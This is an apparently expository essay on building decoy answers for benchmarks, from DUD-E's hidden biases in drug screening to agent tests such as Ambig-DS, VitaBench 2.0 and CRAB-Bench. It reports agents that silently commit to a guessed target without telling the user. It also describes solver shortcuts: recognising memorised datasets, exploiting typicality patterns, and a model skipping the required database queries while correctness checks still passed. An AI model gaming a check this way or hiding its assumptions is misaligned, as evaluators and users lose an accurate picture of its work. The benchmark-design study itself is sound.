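Whether a molecule binds depends on the protein, so a model that sees only the molecule should have little basis for predicting binding to a new protein. Gonczarek, Tomczak and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Architectures for Interaction Prediction in Structure-based Virtual Screening*, trained a simple logistic regression on molecular fingerprints from 72 DUD-E proteins and tested it on the other 30. It reached a mean AUC of 0.904 without any information about the proteins. They list 0.855 for AtomNet, a neural network that does use the protein, and 0.700 for a docking program, though the AtomNet figure comes from a similar but not identical split of the proteins.

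In a more direct test, *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance* (Chen, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) trained a separate neural network for each of the 102 proteins, using three-dimensional grids that showed a molecule docked in the protein. It also trained a second set of networks with a single dummy atom in place of the protein. Both sets had a mean AUC of 0.98, and the average difference per protein was 0.001. Removing the protein only at test time also made almost no difference, so the networks trained with it had hardly used it.

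Chen and colleagues considered two explanations: analogue bias, in which actives for the same protein resemble each other, and decoy bias, in which the rule for selecting decoys leaves a recognisable pattern. To separate the two, they tested the networks that had learned from molecules alone, replacing the test decoys with actives of other proteins, which DUD-E's decoy rule had not selected. The table gives mean AUCs.

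| Network trained on | Tested with DUD-E decoys | Tested with other proteins' actives |
|---|---|---|
| The same protein | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| A protein with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| A protein with a different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

The bottom row is the best evidence of decoy bias. A network trained on an unrelated protein has learned little of use about the new protein's ligands, but it can still recognise DUD-E decoys. Without those decoys, its performance falls to chance. The average of 0.618 includes some extreme cases. For the enzyme COMT, networks trained on 11 unrelated proteins each scored above 0.9.

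The top row hardly changes because the actives still resemble each other, a problem that better decoys can't fully solve. An agent benchmark would have the same problem if its builder wrote all the correct answers from one template.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Context Help?*, scored each molecule by its Tanimoto similarity to the nearest known active, without a trained model. On ten DUD-E proteins, this gave a mean AUC of 0.991. The actives had an average similarity of 0.812 to their nearest active, compared with 0.214 for the decoys. Ten proteins is a small part of DUD-E, but the result fits the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues, whose nearest-neighbour model trained on fingerprints scored above 0.90 on 97 of the 102 proteins.

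Cheng and Zhang also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on one protein and tested them on another. The mean AUC was 0.746, about halfway between chance (0.5) and a perfect score (1). This doesn't support their conclusion that 75% of the discrimination comes from general structural patterns. Their ten proteins also include several from the same families, so some of the transfer may come from similar ligands rather than from the decoys.

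They also report that, on average, half of the actives for a protein were already in ChEMBL, the public database they used for training, but only 0.08% of the decoys were. A model could therefore do well by favoring molecules from its training data. Similarly, if a builder takes correct programs from public repositories and writes new decoys, a language model may have been trained on the correct programs but not on the decoys.

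### How the safety rule became the cue

DUD-E kept the candidates least like any known ligand so that its decoys would almost certainly not bind. But new ligands usually resemble known ones, so distance from the known ligands alone separated decoys from ligands almost perfectly, even though the two groups matched on weight, charge and the other listed properties. Relaxing this similarity rule would make distance less predictive but let in more molecules that bind.

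A hotel benchmark could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its builder can't inspect every entrance, so they take all the decoys from buildings more than a century old, where steps are common. Even if the decoys all have steps and match the right hotel on price and rating, an agent can still find the right hotel by choosing the newest building.

The damage from the cue depends on the solver. Mysinger and colleagues designed DUD-E for docking programs, which don't compare molecules with known ligands, and warned that it was unsuitable for testing methods that do. Chen and colleagues also tested two neural networks that other groups had trained on real protein–ligand structures instead of DUD-E decoys. These scored 0.709 and 0.632 on DUD-E, no better than an ordinary docking program, which scored 0.725. The review *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based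 Deep Learning* accordingly reports the view that DUD-E can still serve as an independent test set for models trained on other data.

That defence is weaker for language agents, which can compare a candidate with anything they have read. The nearest-neighbour method required only some known actives beforehand, and no decoys. One worked example in the prompt could give an agent the same kind of reference.

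### Decoys that nobody tested

Some DUD-E decoys may still bind despite the strict rule. Mysinger and colleagues found only 9,219 molecules that had shown no measurable binding to these proteins in laboratory tests. The other 1.4 million decoys are presumed inactive. *Key Topics in Molecular Docking for Drug Design* calls such undetected binders "latent actives in the decoy set".

Even a few false decoys, which bind the target despite being labeled as non-binders, can distort a benchmark. Suppose 1% of decoys are false, and a perfect program gives every binder the same top score. Its AUC is still 0.995, because only the false decoys tie with the ligands. But with 50 decoys for each ligand, there is one false decoy for every two ligands, so a third of the molecules with the top score count as errors. As programs improve, mislabeled decoys make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

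### Remedies and their costs

**Actives of other proteins** are real drug-like molecules that have not been through a dissimilarity filter, and using them as decoys removed the decoy bias in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. However, they are only presumed not to bind to the new protein, and some molecules bind to several proteins. The networks in that experiment had learned from the old decoys, so the AUC of 0.500 shows that the old cue was gone, but a network trained on the new decoys might find a different one. The equivalent for an agent benchmark is to use the right answer to one task as the decoy in another. For example, a hotel that suits a traveller who can climb stairs could be the decoy for a traveller who cannot.

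**Measured inactives.** The builder uses molecules that a laboratory has tested and found not to bind. Mysinger and colleagues mention MUV, a set that takes its decoys for 17 targets from public screening results. Cheng and Zhang recommend LIT-PCBA, a newer set based on laboratory measurements, as better balanced in structure, but they didn't test it themselves. Measurement is better evidence than dissimilarity that a decoy doesn't bind, though a screen can miss a weak binder. It doesn't ensure that the decoys match, because the inactives are whatever the laboratory happened to test. The builder still has to check balance and look for overlap between the training and test molecules. There are also far fewer measured inactives than untested molecules to choose from.

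A program can design molecules to fit the required properties instead of searching a catalogue for them. *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* presents DeepCoy, a neural network that does this. Its decoys matched the actives' properties better than DUD-E's own decoys did and were about as similar to the actives in structure, with an average similarity score of 0.26, against 0.25 for the originals. This suggests little added risk of false decoys (decoys that are in fact active), but it also suggests that the structural cue is still there. A generated molecule may also be hard or impossible to make, whereas a chemist can buy a DUD-E decoy and test it.

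*Property-Unmatched Decoys in Docking Benchmarks* (2021) warns that tuning a program only against matched decoys can give false confidence, because a real library also contains molecules unlike any ligand. It recommends adding decoys with extreme charges and others typical of the library. An agent benchmark can also include a few plainly wrong answers like Hotel C, scored separately, to check that an agent that notices the entrance also notices the price.

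All of these compromises are made because it is hard to find out whether a molecule binds. Showing that a program is wrong is much easier, since one failing input is enough. A builder of programming decoys therefore doesn't need to make them look different from the correct program to be confident that they are wrong. The builder can run every candidate, keep those that fail, and choose the ones most like the correct program.

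## Matching decoys on distribution and predictability

DUD-E had to find its decoys by searching a catalogue for molecules with the right properties. When the candidates are columns of numbers, a builder can make the decoy instead, as *Ambig-DS* does for 51 prediction tasks.

### Hiding the target

The tasks come from *DSBench* (2024), which includes 74 modelling tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. The agent gets a training table with the right answers and a test table without them, and submits a prediction for every test row. One task is to forecast how many bicycles people rent each hour. The column to predict is called "count" in both the training table and the prompt.

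*Ambig-DS* hides the target column by renaming it val_1 and adding a decoy called val_2. It also renames the weather and calendar columns f_01 to f_08, removes two columns that split rentals by type of customer, and changes "predicted count" in the prompt to "predicted value". The scoring program still compares the agent's submission with the real counts. Across the whole set, the true column is val_1 about as often as val_2.

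The builders needed a decoy column that was wrong but had the same distribution as the true column and was just as predictable. Shuffling the true column would be the simplest way to make a decoy and would preserve the distribution exactly, but nothing in the table could predict the shuffled values. An agent that trained a quick model on each column would therefore reject the decoy at once.

### Building the decoy column

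The first stage is rank-mapping. The builder measures each feature's Spearman correlation with the true column, which compares how the two rank the rows (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse and 0 no relationship). The builder keeps roughly the 70% of features with the weakest correlations, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 40, standardises each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds them up to give every row a score. The row with the lowest score gets the smallest value in the true column, the next row the second smallest, and so on.

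SAS's *Simulate correlated variables by using the Iman-Conover transformation* (2021) describes a 1982 method that reorders the values within columns to give the columns a chosen correlation without changing any column's distribution.

Here is the procedure on six invented rows, with two features to keep it short. Each feature has a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the true column.

| Row | f_01 | f_02 | Score | True value | Rank-mapped | With noise | Decoy |
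|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.88 | 0.29 | −0.59 | 12 | 35 | 32 | 35 |
| B | 1.46 | −0.29 | 1.17 | 20 | 58 | 82 | 58 |
| C | −1.46 | −0.88 | −2.34 | 35 | 12 | 28 | 20 |
| D | 0.88 | 1.46 | 2.34 | 41 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| E | 0.29 | −1.46 | −1.17 | 58 | 20 | −1 | 12 |
| F | −0.29 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 90 | 41 | 35 | 41 |

Row C has the lowest score, so it gets 12, the smallest true value. Row D has the highest and gets 90. The rank-mapped column contains the same six numbers as the true column, but the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.03.

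This column is too easy to predict because it follows directly from features the agent can see. In the second stage, noise calibration, the builder corrects this by adding random noise with a standard deviation η times that of the true column, then ranking the rows again and assigning the true values in the new order. In the table, η is 0.75 and the noise swaps rows C and E. The distribution is still identical to the true column's, and the rank correlation between the two is now −0.09.

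The builder finds η by binary search. Suppose a model can explain 60% of the variation in the true column (an R² of 0.60) and 95% of the variation in the rank-mapped one. Since no feature predicts the noise, adding it cuts the second figure to roughly 0.95 / (1 + η²). Setting η = 1 gives 0.48, which is too low, and η = 0.5 gives 0.76, which is too high. The midpoint, η = 0.75, gives 0.61, which is within the builder's tolerance of 0.02, so the search stops. In practice, the builder measures R² at each step by training a standard model that combines many small decision trees and testing it on held-out rows, rather than relying on a formula.

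For a yes-or-no column, rank-mapping gives "yes" to the rows with the highest scores, and the noise swaps labels between random pairs of rows. The numbers of yeses and noes stay the same.

### How closely the columns matched

The decoy and true columns had exactly the same distribution on all 51 tasks. The median absolute rank correlation between them was 0.018, though the largest was 0.455. A low correlation makes the decoy wrong because a good forecast of one column is then a poor forecast of the other. Submissions that predicted the wrong target averaged 0.13 to 0.17, depending on the agent, on a scale where 0 is a baseline and 1 is the best known result.

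Predictability was harder to match. The decoy's predictability was within 0.02 of the true column's on 29 tasks, within 0.05 on 40 and within 0.10 on 44. On the other seven, the search never got within 0.10, and the largest gap was about 0.30. This may be because noise can only make a column harder to predict, so the search can't help when the decoy starts out less predictable than the true column. The builders kept these seven to preserve the range of tasks. Reporting results with and without them would show whether they affect the findings.

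The builders repeated the comparison with LightGBM and found a similar median gap of 0.020. Because LightGBM is also a tree-based method, this is only weak evidence about other kinds of model. The decoy comes from an equally weighted sum of features, while a real quantity such as bicycle rentals probably depends on some features much more than others. A solver who guessed how the decoy was built could add up the features that correlate weakly with one column and check whether the sum correlates with the other. In the six rows, the sum has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the decoy and 0.03 with the true column.

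The exact match is suspicious. An agent that sorts both columns gets the same list twice, which almost never happens with real measurements. The agent can then infer that somebody made one column from the other, but not which one is the original.

*Panning for Gold* (2016), a statistics paper, sets a stricter standard. It constructs fake copies of features, called knockoffs, such that swapping an irrelevant feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the data unchanged. The equivalent condition for target columns would be that swapping val_1 and val_2 leaves their joint distribution with the features unchanged. No method that looked only at the table could then beat 50% at guessing which column counts. A builder could guarantee this by generating both columns with the same random process and tossing a coin to choose between them, but then neither column would be real data.

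### Six attempts to name the true column

The builders also directly tested whether any of six selectors could pick out the true column. Each selector made one choice per task, so guessing would average 50% accuracy.

| Basis for the choice | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (how spread out the values are) | 58.8% | 45.2–71.2% |
| Predictability, basic tree model | 49.0% | 35.9–62.3% |
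| Predictability, LightGBM | 51.0% | 37.7–64.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with the original task description | 62.7% | 49.0–74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with the table only | 54.9% | 41.4–67.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, using knowledge of the subject | 56.9% | 43.2–70.0% |

Every interval includes 50%. The entropy result suggests how much luck can affect these scores. Two columns with identical distributions have identical entropy, so the entropy selector was presumably choosing between ties, and it still got 30 of 51 right.

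The best selector got 32 of the 51 tasks right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so one such result among six selectors isn't surprising. But the upper end of its interval is 74.7%, so 51 tasks are too few to rule out a fairly serious leak. Also, none of the selectors tried the sum-of-features attack.

Another possible leak is memory. Kaggle datasets are public, so a language model may have seen the original table during training. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, tested this by asking models to fill in missing cells or pick the real row from five. They found signs of prior exposure in four of eight public datasets. On the Titanic passenger data, accuracy fell substantially when they renamed the columns and replaced categories with codes, which suggests that renaming features helps. But it doesn't always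 hide the source. In the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash recognised the dataset and guessed that val_1 and val_2 were its two original customer columns. It predicted their sum, which was the wrong target, and scored 0.692 instead of 0.937.

### What the agents did

The builders ran five agents on each task in three conditions: the original task, the ambiguous version, and the ambiguous version with a chance to ask a question. In the third condition, the agent could inspect the data but not train a model. It then wrote one question of at most 50 words or declined to ask. Another language model, which knew the true column, answered only what the agent had literally asked.

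| Agent | Wrong target, no question | Wrong target, question allowed | Score: original | Score: ambiguous | Score: question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

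Agents that asked no question predicted the wrong target in 39% to 63% of runs. Asking one question recovered between 60% and 89% of the lost score. This recovery is probably a best case, because the answers were always available and true. A real colleague may be busy or mistaken, although a real conversation can also include more than one question.

A model choosing at random between the two columns would pick right and wrong targets equally often. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano did, but GPT-5.4 chose the right target in 27% of runs and a wrong one in 63%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was similarly lopsided. Some of the wrong targets may have been invented, like the bicycle total, rather than either of the two columns. Or these models may have responded to some cue that favours the decoy, which would be leakage in the opposite direction.

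Some tasks may not have been fully undecidable. Runs that chose the right target averaged 0.70 to 0.85, well above the same agents' averages on the original tasks. The builders attribute this to agents choosing correctly more often on tasks that were easier to disambiguate. The evidence is weak because these averages also exclude failed runs, and each covers only 13 to 28 runs.

Many agents noticed the problem. Gemini 3 Flash's working notes mentioned the missing target in 64% of runs. But no agent's final answer invited the user to correct the choice in more than 4% of runs. Although the agents couldn't ask questions in this condition, they could still have written "I assumed you meant val_1".

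How often the agents asked questions when allowed to depended heavily on the instructions. When told only that they could ask one question, they asked on 94% to 100% of ambiguous tasks, but also on 51% to 100% of the original tasks, where nothing was missing. Most of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions were about style preferences. When the instructions warned of a penalty for needless questions, the agents asked on 8% or less of the original tasks, while the rate on ambiguous tasks ranged from 33% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash. With the warning, both Gemini models asked on at least 94% of ambiguous tasks and at most 2% of the original ones, so the builders' conclusion that agents can't reliably tell when to ask is too broad for hidden targets.

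The conclusion fits the other half of *Ambig-DS* better. For this half, the builders took 61 tasks from MLE-bench, another set of Kaggle competitions, and removed the scoring rule without adding a decoy. In one task, the agent must predict which requests for free pizza succeed. The hidden rule rewards ranking requests by probability, but Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted only zeros and ones and scored 0.340 instead of 0.589. When given the warning about needless questions, four of the five agents asked about the missing rule on at most 16% of tasks.

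Language models also helped build the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the edits to the prompts, and a Claude model answered the agents' questions. One of the agents tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also a Claude model. When GPT-5.4 answered Haiku's questions instead, the gain from asking fell only from 0.20 to 0.18. Verifiers from three model families agreed with the final human decisions to keep or reject a task 80% to 85% of the time. Neither check shows whether another model would have proposed different edits.

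The builders kept 51 of the 74 tasks they screened and present the results as evidence that a kind of failure exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. The sample is also small for measuring the effect size. GPT-5.4 Nano lost an average of 0.10 on the ambiguous tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.18.

### A test of whether the agent asks

Unlike the hotel example, *Ambig-DS* is meant to contain nothing that settles the choice, because its builders deliberately removed the deciding evidence. They call the true column a scoring convention, not the only correct reading. The right action is to ask, or to state the assumption clearly if nobody can answer.

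Predicting val_2 therefore does not show that an agent was pursuing the wrong goal. Its mistake is to commit to a guess without telling the user. An agent that silently guesses val_1 makes the same mistake but happens to be right, so a benchmark that counts only correct final answers would reward it. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate websites, separates successful runs in which a reply or other evidence had identified the right item from those in which at least two readings were still possible when the agent chose.

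Counting only finished work has the opposite fault, because it treats a necessary request for information as a failure. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks with parts of the instructions missing or vague. Completion fell by 57.2 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but in some of the unfinished runs the model had stopped to ask for information it needed. They therefore record requests for clarification separately.

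In *InteractComp*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built undecidable decoys for web search. They paired a little-known answer with a more famous one and wrote a question using only facts true of both. The agent could search the web or put yes-or-no questions to a simulated user who knew the remaining facts. To check that asking was necessary, Deng and colleagues searched the first five pages of Google results by hand. They also gave each question to three models that couldn't ask the user anything, and revised it if two or more answered correctly.

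The best of 17 models scored 13.73%, while the best model given all the facts scored 71.50%. Forcing models to ask before answering raised accuracy from about 14% to 40%, so many failures came from not asking. But 14% accuracy doesn't mean the same as it would in *Ambig-DS*, because the famous candidate is always wrong here, and an agent that falls back on it will score far below 50%. A model that learned this pattern could also rule out the famous answer without asking anything.

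### Adding evidence that settles the choice

Undecidable columns are realistic. *TACO* (2026) examined five large business datasets from a data vendor and found that more than 95% of the columns had no description. But a builder who wants to test reasoning about the objective has to put back enough evidence for the agent to work out which column the user needs.

Besides the restored task description, the agent needs a data dictionary that explains what each column records. In the selector test, Claude Opus 4.7 had the original description and still couldn't reliably name the column. *DABstep* (2025) provides a model for adding this information. Its 450 data-analysis tasks come with documents, including a manual whose rules the agent must find and apply to tables of payments and fees. Similarly, *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), which tests database queries, includes a type of ambiguity in which a knowledge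 base defines a concept but the user's request doesn't clearly point to it.

For the bicycle task, the dictionary could describe val_1 as "trips started in the hour, from dock sensors" and val_2 as "expected trips, from the operator's weather and calendar formula". The second description is close to the truth, since the decoy comes from a formula applied to those features. The prompt could then say that the operator wants to replace its old formula because docks keep running empty. An agent that recognizes val_2 as the old formula's output will predict val_1. If the prompt said "predict trips started in the hour", the agent could match the words without thinking about what the forecast was for.

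The builder could instead use a real column as the decoy, such as rentals by registered customers. It would need no invented history, but its distribution would differ from that of total rentals. Registered and total rentals probably also rise and fall together, so a forecast of the decoy might still score well.

The builder should keep the version without the dictionary and run both versions. A solver that has only the table should stay near 50%, and a solver that has read the dictionary and the prompt should nearly always choose val_1. Asking which column to predict is the right response when there is no dictionary, but when there is one, it usually means the agent hasn't read it or hasn't connected it with the operator's problem.

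## Building decoys from constraints in search and planning tasks

*Ambig-DS* had to create a decoy column for each task because the tables contained no wrong column with the right distribution. In search and planning tasks, usable wrong answers often exist already. A booking site lists hundreds of hotels, and most don't suit a given traveller. If the builder can write the request and the hidden objective as lists of constraints, a program can find every possible decoy.

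### Subtracting one set of answers from another

For a set of constraints P, let Ans(P) be the candidates that satisfy every constraint in P. Let C contain all the constraints on a correct answer, and let V contain only the visible ones, which the request states. The possible decoys are the candidates in

Ans(V) − Ans(C)

These candidates meet the whole request but fail at least one constraint that the agent has to infer.

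Suppose a catalogue lists 200 hotels in Porto, and 24 meet the stated request of the traveller who uses a wheelchair. Only 3 of those 24 also have a level entrance, so the other 21 are possible decoys, which the builder then filters. The counts below are invented.

| Filter | Hotels removed | Hotels left |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the request, fails the preference | – | 21 |
| The violation is clear | 5 | 16 |
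| The search tool returns the hotel | 4 | 12 |
| Price and rating match a genuine hotel's | 7 | 5 |

Of the five hotels removed for unclear violations, three have a portable ramp that staff will fetch, so they are arguably accessible. The other two have steps that their pages don't list, so the agent can't find out about them. The search tool never returns the next four, perhaps because their pages list "twin or queen" while the agent searches for "double". The last seven meet the price limit and the minimum rating but differ too much from the genuine hotels. For example, one costs €95 and is rated 9.3, so it looks better than any correct answer.

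Hotels struck off the list of decoys are still in the catalogue. An agent can still book one of the five unclear hotels, and the benchmark would have to mark that booking right or wrong, so the builder should delete those five. The four that the search tool never returns can stay. The seven unmatched hotels can also stay if the benchmark records those bookings separately, because an agent that books the €95 hotel has followed a better visible score, which a matched decoy doesn't offer. After the deletions, the tool returns 15 hotels that meet the request, and an agent choosing among them at random would be right 20% of the time.

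### How VitaBench 2.0 injects decoys

In VitaBench 2.0, Chen and colleagues use a language model to generate the shops, products and trains that an agent can choose from. Another prompt then adds decoys, first having the model sort the constraints into those that anyone could tell from the request and those that require knowledge of the user. If the user asks for a board game for six people, "suits six players" goes in the first group and "uses cards" may go in the second. The two groups correspond to V and the rest of C.

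Each injected product has to meet three rules:

1. It passes every constraint in the literal request. If the user wants coffee sent to the office, the product is coffee and the shop delivers there. Otherwise the agent could reject it without knowing anything about the user.
2. It clearly violates at least one preference. If the user takes no sugar, the decoy has "full sugar" and not "low sugar".
3. The search tool can find it. The tool compares the agent's query with each product's name and tags, so the decoy's name or tags must contain the words that an agent with no knowledge of the user would search for.

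The second rule bans borderline violations, which a grader could reasonably mark either way. Such violations also make it hard to tell what the agent knew. An agent that buys low-sugar coffee may have judged it close enough to the preference, or may never have noticed the preference.

Preferences also change over time in VitaBench 2.0, an average of 48 times per user. One user likes fruit tea, then says that only watermelon still tastes refreshing. The builder therefore has to work out Ans(C) as of the date of the request. Mango tea, a correct answer in March, would be a particularly good decoy in May because it catches agents that remember the user's old preference but missed the change.

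VitaBench 2.0 deliberately departs from the matching rule. Its prompt specifies decoys that look more attractive than the right product, with famous brands, high ratings, competitive prices and names such as "Deluxe" or "Best-Seller". An agent that ignores preferences will choose a decoy much more often than if it were guessing between equal candidates. This isn't unfair, because the agent's instructions rank a preference match above ratings and distance. But a failure could mean either that the agent missed the preference or that it knew the preference and still gave the rating too much weight. Matched decoys would make the second explanation less likely. A model could also learn from the promotional names that the product called "Best-Seller" is usually wrong.

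The simulated user also makes the test harder. It has no access to its own preferences and answers questions about them with phrases like "you decide". It accepts any recommendation that meets the explicit request, including a decoy. This design keeps the user from giving the answer away, but it removes a correction that a real conversation would usually supply. For example, a traveller in a wheelchair would object to a hotel with nine steps.

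The benchmark has 819 tasks for 56 invented users. A language model checked each environment for contradictions, and human experts then reviewed it. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.503 over four runs per task when it could read the user's whole history. It succeeded at least once on 66.4% of tasks and in all four runs on only 33.7%. That gap is a reason to run each decoy more than once, because an agent that avoids a decoy in one run may fall for it in another. The scores also include tasks in which the agent has to notice missing information and ask for it or look it up. The Claude models averaged 27.4 out of 100 on these harder tasks, compared with 46.0 on the ordinary preference tasks.

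### Items that fit no complete plan

In a planning task, a candidate item can satisfy every constraint that applies to it alone and still be wrong because no combination of the other items works with it. *CRAB-Bench* (Wang, Sivaraman and Li, 2026) generates such candidates for trips made up of an outbound flight, a return flight, a hotel and an attraction. Some constraints apply to one item, such as "the flight leaves in the morning". Others link items, such as "the hotel has a room from the day the flight arrives" and "the total stays within the budget".

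The generator first builds a correct trip, called the seed solution, using a constraint solver, which is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of rules. The solver chooses all the linked properties, such as dates and prices, together and then fills in each item's remaining details separately. The generator puts the seed solution's four items in the database and never removes them, so at least one correct trip remains however many wrong items it adds.

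Many of the wrong items fail a requirement for that item alone, like an evening flight for someone who wants to leave in the morning. Others meet all their individual requirements but can't be part of any complete trip. The generator finds these by looking for what Wang and colleagues call universally bad values. A hotel at $400 is universally bad if every available flight costs $350 and the budget is $700. An agent that books the hotel because it looks suitable then can't afford a flight.

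The generator has to repeat this check after each addition. Suppose the seed flight arrives on 20 June and the seed hotel has a room from the same day. The generator can safely add a hotel with rooms only from 22 June, because it fits no flight in the database. But a flight arriving on 22 June, which previously fitted no hotel, would now complete a second correct trip, so the generator takes that flight off its list.

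The published algorithm seems to allow unintended solutions, because it handles one linking constraint at a time and starts each round from the seed items alone, so it doesn't compare items added in different rounds. For example, with a seed flight at $350, a seed hotel at $300 and a budget of $700, the round for dates might add a $100 hotel available from 22 June, since no seed flight arrives then. The round for prices might add a $450 flight arriving on 22 June, since that flight and the $300 hotel exceed the budget. Together, the two additions cost $550 and have matching dates, so they could form an unintended correct trip. The task would then be easier than its labelled difficulty, but the scoring would still be right because *CRAB-Bench* checks the final bookings against the constraints, not against a list of answers. A builder can catch unintended solutions by running the solver on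 the finished database and counting the complete solutions.

*CRAB-Bench* has 200 tasks in four groups of 50, which start from one, two, three or four seed solutions. In the one-seed group, a single correct trip is hidden among about 2,030 wrong items. In the four-seed group there are 53 correct trips on average, because a flight from one seed often goes with a hotel from another. (*AgentCE-Bench*, which also plants candidates that can't belong to the finished solution, lets the builder set their number directly.)

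DeepSeek V3.2, the best of four agents, completed 61% of the tasks, and Qwen3 Coder Next, the worst, completed 20%. The simulated users in these runs were sometimes terse or impatient and revealed details only when asked. With more cooperative users, the same two agents completed 75% and 45%.

Most of these failures had nothing to do with decoys. Among 356 failures to reach a correct set of bookings, the agent booked items that broke the requirements in 23%. In 37% it couldn't handle the payment, and in 25% the user gave up early. A task also fails if the agent books a valid trip after telling the user a different price. To measure how often decoys work, a builder should therefore count the wrong items that agents book rather than rely on the overall pass rate.

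The links between items appear to matter more than the number of wrong items. When the traveller's departure date was fixed, tasks had an average of 2.5 active linking constraints, and the agents completed between 26.9% and 61.5% of them. When the date could fall anywhere within five days, the average rose to 5.5 and completion fell to between 8.3% and 33.3%, although the databases were about the same size. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a flexible date also gives the agent more days to search and the percentages seem to come from only about 25 tasks of each kind.

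### Search questions and their near-misses

A question for a web-search agent is also a list of constraints, but there is no catalogue of candidates. For the 210 questions in *InteractComp*, Deng and colleagues choose the decoy first and then write constraints that fit it. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns striking a projectile that can exceed 100 miles per hour, while opponents try to intercept it in the air. The decoy, baseball, fits this description, but the answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport in which players launch a puck with a long, whip-like rod and defenders stop it with wooden boards. The visible set V contains only what the two sports share, and the full set C adds the rod, the puck and the boards.

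Checking such a question is harder than checking a catalogue because nobody can list everything in Ans(V). The builders revised a question if they found four or more plausible candidates. Independent annotators checked that the answer had every attribute described and that no other answer fitted once the hidden facts were known. If another valid answer turned up, the builders discarded the item and rebuilt it. These checks can establish that the answer is right, but not that agents will choose the intended decoy. On the Hornussen question, one agent asked four questions, made three searches and answered "ice hockey".

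Search may draw agents towards the wrong answer. When models could both search and ask, GPT-5 scored highest, at 13.73%. It scored 25.24% when it could ask but not search, possibly because search results about a famous candidate seem to confirm it, so the agent stops asking. The models also failed in different ways. In 70.5% of GPT-5's failures, it answered after little or no questioning, while in 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's, it had asked and searched but still settled on the wrong candidate.

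A builder can get much tighter control by inventing the candidates. Yoon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HYBRIDRESEARCHER*, do this to make training data for agents that have to combine a database with web search. In one type of task, the agent queries the database to find a company, then searches documents for invented facts about it. Each fact is a clue to another organisation, which is the answer. If there are c clues, the answer satisfies all c of them, and each decoy satisfies exactly c − 1. For a particular clue k, such a near-miss belongs to

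Ans(C − {k}) − Ans(C)

If the builder makes a near-miss for each clue that fails only that clue, an agent has to use every clue to be sure of the answer. An agent that skips clue k can't rule out the near-miss that fails only clue k, so at least two candidates remain and it has to guess. The same is true if it skips several clues. Random wrong answers don't guarantee this, because two or three clues may eliminate all of them.

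However, a complete set of near-misses reveals the answer to anyone who compares the candidates. Suppose the traveller has three unstated preferences: a level entrance, a quiet street and breakfast.

| Hotel | Entrance | Street | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Level | Quiet | Yes |
| Near-miss 1 | Steps | Quiet | Yes |
| Near-miss 2 | Level | Noisy | Yes |
| Near-miss 3 | Level | Quiet | No |

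For each feature, three of the four hotels have the value she wants. An agent that knows nothing about her can pick the most typical hotel and be right every time. The builder can prevent this by adding the four missing combinations, such as a hotel with steps on a noisy street. Each value then appears in exactly half of the eight hotels, and no hotel is more typical than the rest. The added hotels are easier to reject, however, because each fails two or three preferences.

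Chen and colleagues' instructions for their first round of products have this weakness. They require, for each constraint, at least five products that fail only that one, plus three to five products that fail two or three constraints. With four constraints and five near-misses for each, the right value for any constraint appears in 16 of the 21 products, counting the target. That value is still in the majority after adding five products that fail several constraints.

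Yoon and colleagues use a program to check that only one candidate satisfies every clue. They also hide the answer and test whether a model can guess it from the decoys' documents alone, which might catch the typicality pattern. Since their tasks are training data, no agent has a benchmark score on them. The training seems to have worked. On 120 hard questions from a separate benchmark, the share a small model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from about 31% to about 61%. That gain comes from the whole training method, so it doesn't measure how much the near-misses contributed.

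### When a few clues are enough

Decoys have no effect if the agent can reach the answer without considering them. Suppose a question asks for a museum that opened in the 1990s, occupies a former railway station, has fewer than 20 rooms and owns a clock made of whale bone. The builder adds decoy museums that satisfy only the first three clues. An agent that searches for "whale bone clock museum" gets the answer from the first result and never sees the decoys.

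A question has a shortcut if a small subset S of its clues C already gives Ans(S) = {the answer}. The agent can use the shortcut only if it can search for those clues. "Fewer than 20 rooms" might rule out most museums, but few search engines can look for it. A rare name or object is much more useful to the agent. The builder can test for shortcuts by searching for each clue alone and each pair of clues together, which takes 6 + 15 = 21 searches for a question with six clues. If the answer comes up near the top, the builder can make the clue vaguer ("an unusual clock") or plant a decoy that shares it. For example, a decoy museum in a former brewery with a whale-bone clock would send the agent back to the other clues.

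An agent can also skip clues because it remembers the answer or because the question reveals an intermediate step. Yoon and colleagues measured how often this happened when a strong model solved tasks that nominally required both a database and web search. In 79.5% of the runs that reached the correct answer, the model never ran a substantive database query. An ordinary correctness check accepted these runs, even though the model had not done the reasoning the tasks were supposed to require.

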